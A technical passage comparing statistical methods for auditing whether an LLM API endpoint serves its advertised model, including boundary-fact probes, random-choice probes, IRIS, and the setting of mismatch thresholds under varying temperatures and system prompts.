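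Taking eight later samples per prompt would lower the false-alarm rate for five evenly tied prompts to 3.8%, but each check would require 40 requests instead of 15.

The deployed version keeps the 15 requests and averages a distance over the five prompts. For each prompt, it computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token frequencies. If the initial frequencies are exactly 50–50, three identical later answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. One unanimous prompt no longer decides the result, because its distance is averaged with the other four. An auditor who flags averages of 0.4 or more will flag an unchanged endpoint only when at least four prompts are unanimous, which happens 1.6% of the time. The auditor will always flag a change that breaks all five ties, since the average is then 0.5, but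 will flag a change that breaks only three ties 44% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues chose the distance because they needed a score with an adjustable threshold, and they used several prompts because this improved detection. Five prompts sampled ten times each did better than one prompt sampled 50 times. The version with five prompts and three samples reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Gao and colleagues' test, run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

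Like log-probability tracking, border inputs work best for comparing an endpoint with its own past. When two providers serve the same model, a border input on one has only 2.4 times the odds of being a border input on the other. A provider could also remove the ties at temperature 0 by switching to deterministic serving, and the audit would detect a change although the weights were the same.

### Facts near a model's knowledge boundary

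Instead of near-ties, the KBF method of Fang and colleagues uses numerical facts that the reference recalls consistently but other models often don't. The recalled value can be wrong and still be useful. If a model always gives the same incorrect boiling point for an obscure chemical, that mistake helps identify it because another model is unlikely to make the same one.

The auditor builds the set of questions in four steps:

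1. Choose a subject such as boiling points, and fix a question template, a valid range and a rule for when two numbers match.
2. Ask the reference for names and values in that subject, then discard duplicates and impossible values.
3. Ask the reference each question again with different prompt wordings and sampling settings. Keep a question only if every answer is valid and they all match.
4. Where useful, also ask a cheaper model, and keep the questions on which it disagrees with the reference.

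Fang and colleagues tested the idea on four models, comparing each model's new answers with its own stored answers and with those of the other three. For common facts, other models matched the reference's answers 78% to 96% of the time, which makes the models hard to distinguish. For boundary facts, the reference matched its own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them only 44% to 79% of the time. For very obscure facts, the reference matched its own earlier answers just 39% to 45% of the time. Other models still answered the obscure questions differently, but the reference's own inconsistency made the difference hard to measure.

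Step 3 reduces benign variation by removing questions whose answers change with the settings, but it can't remove all of the self-noise. Across 16 production models, between 105 and 681 questions survived per model, and the mismatch rate on them ranged from 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The audit then checks whether the endpoint's mismatch rate is higher than the reference's self-noise can plausibly explain.

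Generating 3,696 questions for six flagship models cost $7.07, and the auditor can reuse them until the reference model changes. One audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model that Fang and colleagues added in September 2026, cost $0.67.

This stability makes the method somewhat less sensitive. A light fine-tune or a change of precision may leave nearly all of these facts intact. Fang and colleagues treat quantization as a deployment variation that the audit should tolerate. An auditor who regards an undisclosed 8-bit version as fraud would need a more sensitive probe.

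### Random choices

When asked to choose at random, language models favor certain answers, which differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53, while GPT-4o mostly chose among 42, 37 and 57. The full study used ten such tasks, including colors, animals and coin flips, in four languages. Collecting about 326,000 answers from 165 models cost $34.

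Bruckner compares the answer frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when one answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads across answers. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and another 50%, their divergence is about 0.15.

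When the same model's answers were split into two halves, the divergence between the halves, averaged over all the questions, had a median of 0.140. It is above zero because 15 answers per question give only a rough estimate of the frequencies. The median was 0.227 for the same model served by two providers and 0.463 for two different models. These last two groups overlap, since ten of the 34 pairs of providers serving the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Some of those providers may have been serving something else, but Bruckner points out that benign causes could also explain the gaps.

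With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. With eight questions (about 120 requests) instead of 40, the rate was 10.6%. At the 7.3% threshold, an auditor who tested 100 honest endpoints would expect to flag about seven, even with a reference collected from the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

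In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use similar questions in a formal test. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and use a chi-squared test to compare the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored reference answers per question. The test measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if both endpoints returned each answer at the same rate. For example, if the reference returned "7" in 600 of 1,000 answers and the audited endpoint returned it in 20 of 50, the p-value is 0.005.

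To combine the five p-values, they use the Cauchy combination test, in which one strong result can outweigh several uninformative ones. It computes

C = (1/5) Σⱼ tan(π(0.5 − pⱼ))

and converts C back into a single p-value. If one question gives 0.005 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.025. For four models that they examined closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time under fixed settings. But even minor changes to the system prompt or sampling settings often caused it to reject an honest endpoint.

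How an audit treats malformed answers and refusals also affects the balance between sensitivity and robustness. Miao and colleagues give malformed answers their own category. This makes a model that follows instructions badly easier to recognize, but a wrapper that changes the format can raise a false alarm. Bruckner leaves out refusals and invalid answers so that a new safety filter isn't mistaken for a new model.

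IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompts the API for random numbers or short random strings, such as eight digits. It converts each answer into 179 measurements, including how often each symbol appears and how often it repeats. A classifier trained on answers from known models then estimates the probability that the reference produced the answer. Each answer's score is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the audit averages the scores.

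Before contacting the audited endpoint, IRIS runs a small trial on known models to choose how many requests to send. The chance of ranking an honest endpoint as more suspicious than a substitute falls roughly exponentially as requests increase. For example, if the trial estimates this chance as 0.3 × exp(−0.5m) after m requests, the auditor needs seven requests to bring it below 1%. The actual procedure uses more cautious estimates of the two constants (0.3 and 0.5 in this example).

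Partial substitution requires more requests, because most answers still come from the advertised model. IRIS therefore looks for "tells", answers that the reference would rarely give. If the substitution rate is ε and the substitute produces a tell with probability q, then

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests are enough to keep the chance of seeing no tell below δ. For a 10% substitution rate, a substitute that produces a tell half the time and a 5% chance of missing it, m is 60. This works only if the reference itself almost never produces a tell. When two models are so similar that neither has a distinctive answer, the cost grows with 1/ε², so halving the substitution rate quadruples the number of requests.

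Changes in temperature have little effect on IRIS. In one comparison, it estimated a substitution rate of 4% when only the temperature had changed and 53% when the model had changed. But it also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open-weight model. Its developers attribute this to quantization and differences in GPU software. If the auditor accepts those differences as benign, these flags are false alarms.

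Probes that ask a model to choose at random need a nonzero temperature, because at temperature 0 repeating the question adds almost no evidence. A model that does hidden reasoning before it answers may also choose differently from one that answers at once, so Bruckner excluded endpoints whose reasoning could not be turned off.

### Matching the method to the audit

An auditor who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed since yesterday can accept an occasional alarm over new hardware in exchange for sensitivity. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking this way, as a cheap monitor whose alerts lead to a fuller investigation. Boundary facts are better for an auditor who wants to know whether a relay serves the advertised model but doesn't know its settings, and so needs answers that stay the same when the settings change. When Fang and colleagues compared 16 endpoints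 with themselves, KBF raised no false alarms, the text-similarity test raised one and IRIS raised four. Fang and colleagues developed KBF, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

The request counts below are for one check of the audited endpoint and leave out the work of building the reference.

| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Sensitivity to small changes | Expected self-noise |
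|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (MMD) | Text | About 250 | Moderate: detects 8-bit weights and watermarks | High: almost every text differs |
| Rank-based test | Text, plus a local copy of the model | One per prompt, often 200 or so | Moderate: can detect 4-bit weights | High for single answers, but ranks spread evenly if settings match |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10, one token each | Very high: one step of fine-tuning | Low within one endpoint, with possible fixed gaps between hosts |
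| Border inputs (B3IT) | Text at low temperature | 15, one token each | Very high: one step of fine-tuning | Very high: two answers to an evenly tied prompt differ half the time |
| Boundary facts (KBF) | Text | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | Low: aimed at a different model | 1.3% to 16.2% of answers |
| Random choices | Text with sampling on | From under 10 to about 250 | Moderate to high: can detect quantization | High for single answers; median divergence 0.14 within a model, 0.23 between providers |

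## Measuring the effect of temperature, system prompts and wrappers

An honest relay may run the advertised model at a temperature the auditor never tried, behind a system prompt the auditor can't see. A self-noise figure from a single configuration leaves out the effect of such differences. To include it, the auditor runs the reference endpoint several times under each configuration an honest provider might plausibly use and compares the answers within and between configurations.

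### Choosing the configurations

*API-TAIL* provides a useful starting list of settings to test. For two open-weight models, it covers temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 with several top-p and top-k cut-offs, the models' own default sampling settings, a default system prompt, presence penalties of 1.5 and 2.0, repetition penalties of 1.05 and 1.10, and different numerical precisions. Its developers could set all of these because they ran the models themselves, but a commercial reference endpoint lets the auditor change only some of them.

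Such differences are common. API-TAIL's developers classified 36 endpoints that served the two models through OpenRouter. Ten used 4-bit weights, were documented as adding their own system prompt, or ignored the requested temperature.

An auditor who expects to test endpoints built for particular products needs more than one default system prompt. Useful additions are a few role prompts ("You are a customer support agent"), a long coding-agent prompt, and a prompt with retrieved documents pasted in. The last imitates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

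The auditor should also record how many answers are usable under each configuration. Fang and colleagues leave unreadable and out-of-range answers out of the mismatch count, so a wrapper that breaks the answer format shrinks the sample instead of raising the mismatch rate. In Bruckner's study, 97.6% of answers were valid overall, but only 60.6% for one model that often replied in full sentences.

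### A small grid

Suppose an auditor has 100 probes with stored answers, and tests the reference at three temperatures, with and without a system prompt that tells it to act as a shop assistant. Running every probe five times in each of the six configurations produces 3,000 answers. The numbers below are invented.

| System prompt | Temperature | Mismatches in each run | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
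| None | 0 | 3, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.7 | 4, 5, 2, 5, 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.0 | 6, 3, 5, 7, 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Shop assistant | 0 | 8, 7, 9, 8, 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Shop assistant | 0.7 | 9, 11, 8, 7, 10 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Shop assistant | 1.0 | 14, 11, 16, 11, 13 | 13 | 4.5 |

The variance within configurations is the average of the last column, which is 2.0. The variance between configurations comes from the six means, but those means also contain a little noise because each is based on only five runs. With r for the number of runs per configuration, the auditor subtracts that noise:

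between = (variance of the means) − (within / r)

The configuration means have a variance of 14, so the between-configuration variance is 14 − 2.0/5 = 13.6. Adding the within-configuration variance of 2.0 gives a total of 15.6, 87% of which comes from the choice of configuration.

An auditor who had repeated only the settings in the first row would have seen two to four mismatches in each run and concluded that the reference was very stable. Those five runs total 15 mismatches in 500 answers. From that total, the cautious rule from the 3-against-8 example takes 5.3% as the highest plausible rate and flags an endpoint at 10 or more mismatches in 100 answers. Although all 30 runs came from the same model, this threshold flags 7 of the 15 runs with a system prompt, including all five at temperature 1.0, and none of the 15 runs without one.

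Repeating the first row 30 times instead of five would have made the estimate of 3 more precise, but it would also have lowered the threshold and flagged the shop assistant even more often. When queries are limited, the auditor usually learns more from a few runs in each of many configurations than from many runs in one.

The grid also shows that the two settings interact. At temperature 0, the system prompt adds five mismatches, and without the prompt, raising the temperature to 1.0 adds two. An auditor who tested each change separately would expect 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 mismatches from both together, but the actual mean is 13. Testing every combination reveals such interactions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four temperatures, five system prompts and three penalty settings make 60 configurations, which require 30,000 answers at the same number of runs. Most auditors will have to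 pick a smaller set of likely combinations.

In Bruckner's data, a model at temperature 0 gave the same answer every time to 90.4% of the questions when all requests went to one provider, but to only 84.5% when requests for the same model went to several providers. Some providers gave stable answers that differed from each other's, so an auditor who repeated questions at only one provider would have missed these differences.

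Recording results for each question separately lets the auditor remove the questions whose answers change under benign variation. If the shop-assistant prompt always changes the same five answers, dropping those five questions removes most of its effect. The auditor then needs fresh runs to measure the remaining noise, because the runs used to choose the questions will understate it.

### Five methods under six configurations

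Fang and colleagues tested five audit methods on unfamiliar configurations. Their own method, KBF, uses questions about obscure numerical facts, while IRIS uses requests for random numbers and strings. Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing compares whole texts. LLMmap sends eight hand-written questions, some of them about the model itself, and finds the closest match in a library of stored models. ZeroPrint changes a few words in coding prompts and measures how much the responses change.

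The experiment used five models with a range of prices, from the cheap Qwen3.5-9B through GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.7 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the honest trials, the audited endpoint served the advertised model. In the substitution trials, it served another model from the same price tier or a lower one, giving ten pairs of advertised and substituted models. Each method was tested under six configurations, for a total of 30 honest trials and 60 substitution trials. Each cell in the table gives the false alarms out of 5, followed by the detections out of 10.

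| Configuration | KBF | IRIS | LLMmap | ZeroPrint | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: no role prompt, temperature 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 8 | 3, 6 | 4, 7 | 4, 10 |
| C1: finance compliance, temperature 0.2 | 0, 10 | 1, 8 | 3, 10 | 5, 7 | 5, 10 |
| C2: enterprise policy, temperature 0, RAG | 0, 10 | 1, 8 | 3, 8 | 4, 7 | 5, 10 |
| C3: customer support, temperature 0.3 | 0, 10 | 1, 8 | 3, 7 | 3, 8 | 5, 10 |
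| C4: medical triage, temperature 0.1, RAG | 0, 10 | 1, 8 | 4, 7 | 3, 8 | 5, 10 |
| C5: academic writing, temperature 0.7 | 0, 10 | 2, 8 | 3, 8 | 4, 8 | 5, 10 |
| False alarms in 30 honest trials | 0 | 6 | 19 | 23 | 29 |
| Detections in 60 substitution trials | 60 | 48 | 46 | 45 | 60 |

Model Equality Testing flagged every substitute but also nearly every honest endpoint, so its flags carried almost no information. ZeroPrint did no better than chance, flagging 77% of honest endpoints and 75% of substitutes. IRIS flagged 20% of honest endpoints and 80% of substitutes, and only KBF separated the two groups completely.

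With zero false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, assuming the trials were independent. They probably weren't, because they involved only five models, and a model that is stable under one role prompt is likely to be stable under the next. In the extreme case where each model either always passes or always fails, there are effectively only five trials and the upper limit is 45%. All five models had self-noise of 6% or less in Fang and colleagues' earlier measurements. The three noisiest models in their pool, with self-noise between 11.7% and 16.2%, weren't in this test.

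### How fair the comparison was

Fang and colleagues developed KBF, and they also adapted the other methods to the test. The results for Model Equality Testing suggest that the adaptation mattered. Under C0, which has no role prompt and no retrieved documents, the method flagged four of the five honest endpoints. But when they compared each of 16 endpoints with itself in a plain test, it flagged only one. The 16 included all five of these models, so at least three passed the plain test but failed under C0.

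Temperature is the most likely explanation. According to the appendix, which doesn't give the temperature, the plain test compared two independent batches of 250 Wikipedia continuations from each model. If Fang and colleagues used temperature 1, as Gao and colleagues did in their main tests, both batches were sampled at temperature 1. Under C0, the test would then have compared the same kind of reference with answers sampled at temperature 0.

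A test that compares samples drawn at temperature 0 with samples drawn at temperature 1 is almost certain to reject. Ten continuations of one passage are nearly identical at temperature 0 and nearly all different at temperature 1. Suppose two 50-token continuations agree at 5 positions when both come from temperature 1, at all 50 when both come from temperature 0, and at 7 when there is one of each. The maximum mean discrepancy is then 5 + 50 − 2 × 7 = 41, far above the value of about zero expected from two equal distributions. The distributions would in fact differ, but the choice of reference would have caused the false alarm.

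Fang and colleagues suggest that the other methods may have done worse because the configuration differed from the one used for their references. According to the appendix, they kept the original reference and threshold for IRIS and collected new answers only from the audited endpoint. An auditor who knew the endpoint's settings could avoid much of the problem by collecting a new reference under the same settings. Relay customers usually don't know them, so the test realistically shows the risk of relying on a reference from one configuration. It doesn't show how well Model Equality Testing works with a matching reference.

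KBF had two advantages in the stress test. Its screening keeps only questions that the reference model answers consistently under several prompts and at temperatures up to 0.7, the highest temperature tested. Its prompt also tells the model to answer from memory and adds "Do not use any context from system instructions or prior conversation". Both are sensible features that benefit an auditor who uses KBF. But the developers of another method could screen its probes in the same way, and the stress test didn't include any other method screened this way.

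Role prompts explain few of LLMmap's false alarms. It flagged three of the five honest endpoints under C0 and three or four under every other configuration, so most of its errors were present before any wrapper was added. Its stored references already covered 75 prompt configurations, which may be why the wrappers made so little difference. Fang and colleagues count LLMmap as correct only if the advertised model is the closest match in the library. This rule is harsh when the library contains closely related models, because an honest endpoint is flagged even if its advertised model ranks second.

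Similarly, IRIS raised false alarms in 25% of the plain tests and 20% of the stress tests, although its nominal level was 1%. The rate was already too high in the plain tests, so its main problem in this set-up was poor calibration.

ZeroPrint's false alarm rate rose from one in 16 in the plain test to four in five under C0. But Fang and colleagues had chosen its threshold to give the best results on the plain test's scores, so the one-in-16 rate was probably too low.

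Most of the six configurations change the role prompt and the temperature together, so the table can't show which setting caused a false alarm. A grid like the invented one above could separate the two effects, for example by running the finance prompt at temperature 0 as well as 0.2.

### KBF with more models, agents and routes

Fang and colleagues ran several more tests on KBF alone. In the broadest, they tested all 16 of their original models under five configurations from a collection made for LLMmap, including role prompts, instructions to reason step by step and inserted documents. KBF raised 2 false alarms in 80 trials. Both came from the five trials on GLM-4.7-Flash, which has a self-noise of 16.2%. For an auditor of that model, two in five is a more relevant false alarm rate than the overall 2.5%.

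Coding agents are a hard test of a wrapper's effect because their instructions are so long. Fang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Claude Code, GPT-5.4 through Codex, and both models through OpenClaw, which adds about 30 kilobytes of text. They gave each agent a document containing the probes and had it answer within its normal session, with no control over the temperature. None of the four set-ups raised a false alarm.

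The mismatch rates are more informative than the verdicts. In the Claude Code session, which included an explicit instruction to answer from memory, only 0.45% of answers failed to match. The two OpenClaw sessions had mismatch rates near 5%, while the same models' self-noise through the ordinary API was 1.3% and 1.6%. OpenClaw's wrapper therefore probably changed some answers, but the threshold was loose enough that they didn't trigger a flag. A heavier wrapper or a stricter threshold could have caused a false alarm. Reports of such tests should therefore give the mismatch rate under each configuration as well as the number of flags.

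Changing the provider had much less effect. KBF accepted Claude Sonnet 4.6 through all five routes that Fang and colleagues tried, with mismatch rates between 5.75% and 6.44%. If they used their September probe set for this model, which has 436 questions, the highest and lowest rates differ by about three answers, no more than chance would produce. IRIS, however, flagged the route through Amazon Bedrock, where 10 of 64 answers (16%) looked atypical, compared with about 5% expected from an honest endpoint (p = 0.001).

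In another test, each of 15 other models received a system prompt saying it was Claude Opus 4.6. All 15 still matched their own earlier answers to the factual questions, which included boiling points. An instruction about identity may change what a model calls itself, but it had little effect on these answers.

Four further experiments changed the question format, for instance by replacing fill-in-the-blank sentences with ordinary questions or by sending questions one at a time. In each format, KBF raised no false alarms in five honest trials and detected all ten substitutions. Because each format had a new reference, the experiments show that an auditor can choose among formats, but they don't test a wrapper that changes the format on only one side of the comparison.

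### When the wrapper changes the answer

The harder trials tested three models under five settings: temperature 1.0, a system prompt asking for approximate answers, a system prompt in another language, 2,000 characters of padding, and contradictory examples. Fang and colleagues report that 13 of the 15 trials passed. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed under all five settings, and its mismatch rate never changed by more than 3.3 percentage points.

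Kimi-K2 failed under the request for approximate answers, with a mismatch rate of 20.0% against a self-noise of 4.7%. The mismatches come from rounding. The tolerance for boiling points is 3 degrees, so rounding a stored value of 126 °C to "about 130" produces a mismatch even though the stored fact has not changed. Release years and chromosome counts must match exactly, so any rounding there also counts as a mismatch.

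GPT-4.1-nano failed at temperature 1.0, with a mismatch rate of 18.5%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to its small set of 109 probes and its high self-noise of 7.3%. This failure is hard to reconcile with their main rule, which sets the highest plausible rate for this model at 15.3% and would flag it only at 24 mismatches, or 22%. Under that rule, several stronger models passed with similar rates on the same probe set. This trial may have used a different baseline. Either way, the mismatch rate more than doubled when the temperature went up.

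In these two failures and the two from GLM-4.7-Flash, the setting changed more of the model's numbers than the threshold allowed. A request to approximate can do this to any model. Temperature does it mainly to models with weak recall, where the stored answer has a close alternative. Suppose the stored value's logit is 1 higher than that of the only alternative. At temperature 0, the model always gives the stored value. At 0.7, it gives the stored value 81% of the time, so the question passes two screening checks at that temperature 65% of the time. If the audits then run at temperature 1.0, the model gives the wrong value in 27% of them.

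An honest provider might use the settings that Fang and colleagues call adversarial. Temperature 1.0 is an ordinary choice and the only one that Anthropic's newer models accept. Those models still seem to have low self-noise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which both have this restriction, measured 1.7% and 2.6% in September. A request for approximate answers is also plausible, since a provider might well want a chatbot to round its figures. An auditor who wants to treat these settings as honest should include them when screening questions and measuring self-noise.

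### Evidence from other groups

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested Model Equality Testing on honest endpoints whose providers had added a system prompt. It raised false alarms in 67% of cases, and the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues raised them in 53%. The *AgentProv* method, which looks at which software tools a model calls and ignores the text it writes, raised them in 7%. Like Fang and colleagues, Wang, Zhao and colleagues have their own method to promote. Still, two groups with different methods have found that hidden system prompts often cause false alarms in text comparisons.

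Wang and colleagues also found that token counts can help identify the cause. On commercial endpoints where their method and Model Equality Testing disagreed, the disagreements were consistent with token counts that suggested a hidden system prompt. An API usually reports how many input tokens it processed, and a provider's extra instructions may add to that number. An auditor who sends a 20-token question and sees 320 input tokens has good reason to suspect a system prompt before a different model.

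For methods that ask a model to choose at random, the effect of temperature depends on how much it changes. On a typical question in Bruckner's study, the most popular answer made up 71% of replies at temperature 1. If there is only one other answer, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises that share to 78%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.005. This is much smaller than the median divergence of 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers to a question. At temperature 0, the popular answer makes up 100% of replies and the divergence rises to 0.16, which is about twice that median but well below the median of 0.489 between different models. These methods should therefore miss a small change in temperature, but they may detect a drop to 0.

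*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the IRIS paper, tested temperatures from 0 to 2 and found that each query revealed most about the model's identity near 1. Temperature 0 can also cause false alarms because the answers repeat. Fang and colleagues' version of IRIS spreads 64 requests over six prompts, which at temperature 0 yield only about six distinct answers, each repeated ten or eleven times. The binomial test treats these copies as independent evidence, so a single atypical answer is enough to trigger a flag. None of the five honest endpoints was falsely flagged this way under C0, but an auditor can't rely on that.

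The effect of system prompts on single-word answers is less well documented. Bruckner used the same system prompt throughout and left rewording the questions to future work. Minor prompt changes easily triggered Miao and colleagues' test, so an auditor who relies on random choices should include several system prompts in the grid, even if that leaves room for only two or three temperatures.

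## Setting a threshold from repeated queries to one reference

An auditor can set a threshold by sending the same probes to one reference endpoint twice and counting how many answers differ. This threshold accounts for variation within only one deployment configuration. KBF, the boundary-fact method of Fang and colleagues, fully specifies a rule for turning that count into a threshold, and an auditor can use the same rule with any probe whose answers are scored as either matching or not matching.

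### The calculation

1. Fix the probes, the stored answers and the rule for a match. None of them may change after this point.
2. Ask the reference every question again, with the settings the audit will use. Count the valid answers, n₀, and the mismatches among them, k₀.
3. Compute p₀, the highest mismatch rate that is still plausible given those counts.
4. Ask the audited endpoint the same questions, and count its valid answers, n, and mismatches, k.
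5. Compute the probability of k or more mismatches if the true rate were p₀. Flag the endpoint if this is below 5%.

The second step needs fresh answers, because the ones used for screening all agreed.

For the third step, Fang and colleagues use the cautious bound from the 3-against-8 example, known as the one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound. At that rate, k₀ or fewer mismatches have a probability of 1%:

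Σ C(n₀, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.01, summed over i = 0 to k₀

C(n₀, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n₀. The solution is the 99th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k₀ + 1 and n₀ − k₀, which any spreadsheet can compute. The fifth step is a one-sided binomial test:

p-value = Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = k to n

The two percentages limit different sources of false alarms. In at most 1% of calibrations, the reference produces so few mismatches by chance that p₀ falls below its true mismatch rate. When p₀ is high enough, the auditor flags an endpoint that errs as often as the reference less than 5% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate for such an endpoint is therefore below 6%, and usually far lower, because the true rate is usually well under p₀.

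### Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through

Fang and colleagues list 224 probes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a self-noise of 1.3%, or 3 mismatches. The calculation below assumes that all 224 answers were valid in both the calibration and the audit.

With k₀ = 3 and n₀ = 224, the bound is 4.41%. In Excel the formula is BETA.INV(0.99, 4, 221). An endpoint with that rate would average 9.9 mismatches. It would have a 7.3% chance of reaching 15 or more and a 4.1% chance of reaching 16 or more. The cut-off is therefore 16 mismatches, or 7.1% of the answers.

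The cut-off is more than five times the observed count, which gives honest endpoints a wide margin. If an endpoint's true mismatch rate is 1.3%, the rule flags it about once in ten million audits. If calibration underestimated the rate by chance and the true rate is twice as high, the rule flags it about once in 2,400 audits. At a true rate of 5%, close to the same model's rate inside the OpenClaw coding agent, the rule flags 10% of audits because 5% is above the bound.

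The same margin makes small substitution rates hard to detect. In an earlier experiment by Fang and colleagues, other models gave the wrong answer to 21% to 56% of a reference's boundary questions. The table shows how often the Sonnet cut-off detects a relay that sends some questions to a substitute and the rest to the real model, choosing independently for each question.

| Substitution rate | Substitute mismatches on 25% of questions | Substitute mismatches on 50% |
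|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 32% |
| 20% | 29% | 98% |
| 30% | 79% | over 99% |

A relay that diverts one request in ten to a substitute model will usually pass, even if the substitute is wrong half the time. On one of the commercial relays that Fang and colleagues audited, Sonnet 4.6 passed with a mismatch rate of 5.4%, four times its self-noise. Either a heavy wrapper around the real model or occasional substitution could explain that result.

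More calibration runs narrow the margin. If the auditor ran the reference four times and found 12 mismatches in 896 answers, the self-noise would be the same, but the bound would fall to 2.5% and the cut-off to 11 mismatches. The extra runs are cheap, since one KBF audit cost at most $0.24 for any of the 16 original models at March 2026 prices. But a tighter cut-off is also more likely to flag harmless differences in configuration.

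### A noisy reference

The gap between self-noise and cut-off depends on the number of probes and on how noisy the reference is. The table applies the same rule to four of the models, using mismatch counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Reference | Probes | Mismatches in calibration | Bound | Cut-off | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 681 | 29 (4.3%) | 6.4% | about 55 (8.1%) | 3.8 |
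| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 224 | 3 (1.3%) | 4.4% | 16 (7.1%) | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 309 | 50 (16.2%) | 21.6% | 80 (25.9%) | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 109 | 8 (7.3%) | 15.3% | 24 (22.0%) | 14.7 |

If a substitute model answers every request and mismatches on 25% of a reference's questions, the rule would almost always catch it when it is served as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 38% of the time when it is served as GLM-4.7-Flash. If the substitute mismatches on 50% of the questions, a relay that sends it 12% of the requests for Sonnet, or 28% of those for GLM-4.7-Flash, has an even chance of passing.

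Real misses follow the same pattern. Fang and colleagues tested 85 "upgrades", in which the endpoint served a more expensive model than it advertised. KBF missed 13, all with references that had at most 115 probes and a bound of at least 10.7%. In ten of these, the advertised model was GPT-4.1-nano, and the flagship models served in its place got 17% to 21% of its questions wrong, just under the 22% cut-off. A relay has little reason to serve a better model than it sells, but the misses show that a wide bound can hide a completely different model.

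Fang and colleagues also made their references noisier on purpose by leaving out the step that removes unstable questions. This raised the bound for all four references they tried. With GPT-5.4 as the reference and Sonnet 4.6 as the substitute, they detected the substitution in 49 of 100 random selections of 200 questions, down from 99.

A wide margin doesn't guarantee protection from false alarms either. Both false alarms in the 80 trials with varied prompts came from GLM-4.7-Flash. If its true mismatch rate had stayed at 16.2%, the chance of a single flag would have been below one in ten thousand. Even at the bound of 21.6%, two or more flags in five trials would occur less than 2% of the time. The prompts almost certainly raised the rate itself, and a bound calculated from one configuration can't account for that.

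### Fixed margins from 1% to 10%

A simpler rule adds the same number of percentage points to every reference's self-noise. Fang and colleagues tried ten such margins on 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier, and on 16 honest endpoints.

| Margin, in points | Detections out of 155 | False alarms out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 2 |
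| 2 | 155 | 1 |
| 3 | 155 | 1 |
| 4 | 155 | 0 |
| 5 | 155 | 0 |
| 6 | 155 | 0 |
| 7 | 154 | 0 |
| 8 | between 145 and 154 | 0 |
| 9 | between 145 and 154 | 0 |
| 10 | 145 | 0 |

The paper's text doesn't give detection counts for margins of 8 and 9 points, but they must lie between the counts for the margins on either side, because widening the margin can never increase the number of detections. The Clopper–Pearson rule detected all 155 substitutions with no false alarms, as did the margins from 4 to 6 points.

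The choice of rule hardly matters on this evidence, because most substitutes were so far from the reference that any reasonable threshold would catch them. The 7-point threshold missed only one substitution, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Clopper–Pearson rule caught it because its gaps for those two models are narrower than 7 points.

The rules would differ more with small or noisy probe sets. For GPT-4.1-nano, a fixed margin of 5 points would flag an endpoint at 14 mismatches instead of 24. If the true mismatch rate is 10% and the observed eight in 109 was low by chance, an honest endpoint would reach 14 in roughly a fifth of audits. An auditor who picks a margin from a table like this one should also test it on new endpoints, since the margin that looks best in the table does so partly by chance.

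### Errors that arrive in batches

The binomial formula treats the 224 answers as independent trials. But KBF sends its questions in groups of up to ten from one subject, so a fault in one request can spoil several answers. If the model skips a line in a numbered list, for instance, the answers below it may be matched to the wrong questions. KBF tries to catch such faults and repeats the request, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that independence remains an assumption and that their p-values depend on it.

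Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each request, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two questions in the same request. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The variance of the mismatch count is 1.9 times the binomial variance, so 224 answers carry about as much information as 118 independent ones.

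In the Sonnet example, this means that an endpoint whose true mismatch rate is exactly at the 4.4% bound would reach 16 mismatches in about 10% of audits instead of 4%. The bound is also too low. Using 118 as the number of answers and scaling the mismatches in the same way gives a bound of about 6.4% and a cut-off of roughly 24 mismatches, or 11%.

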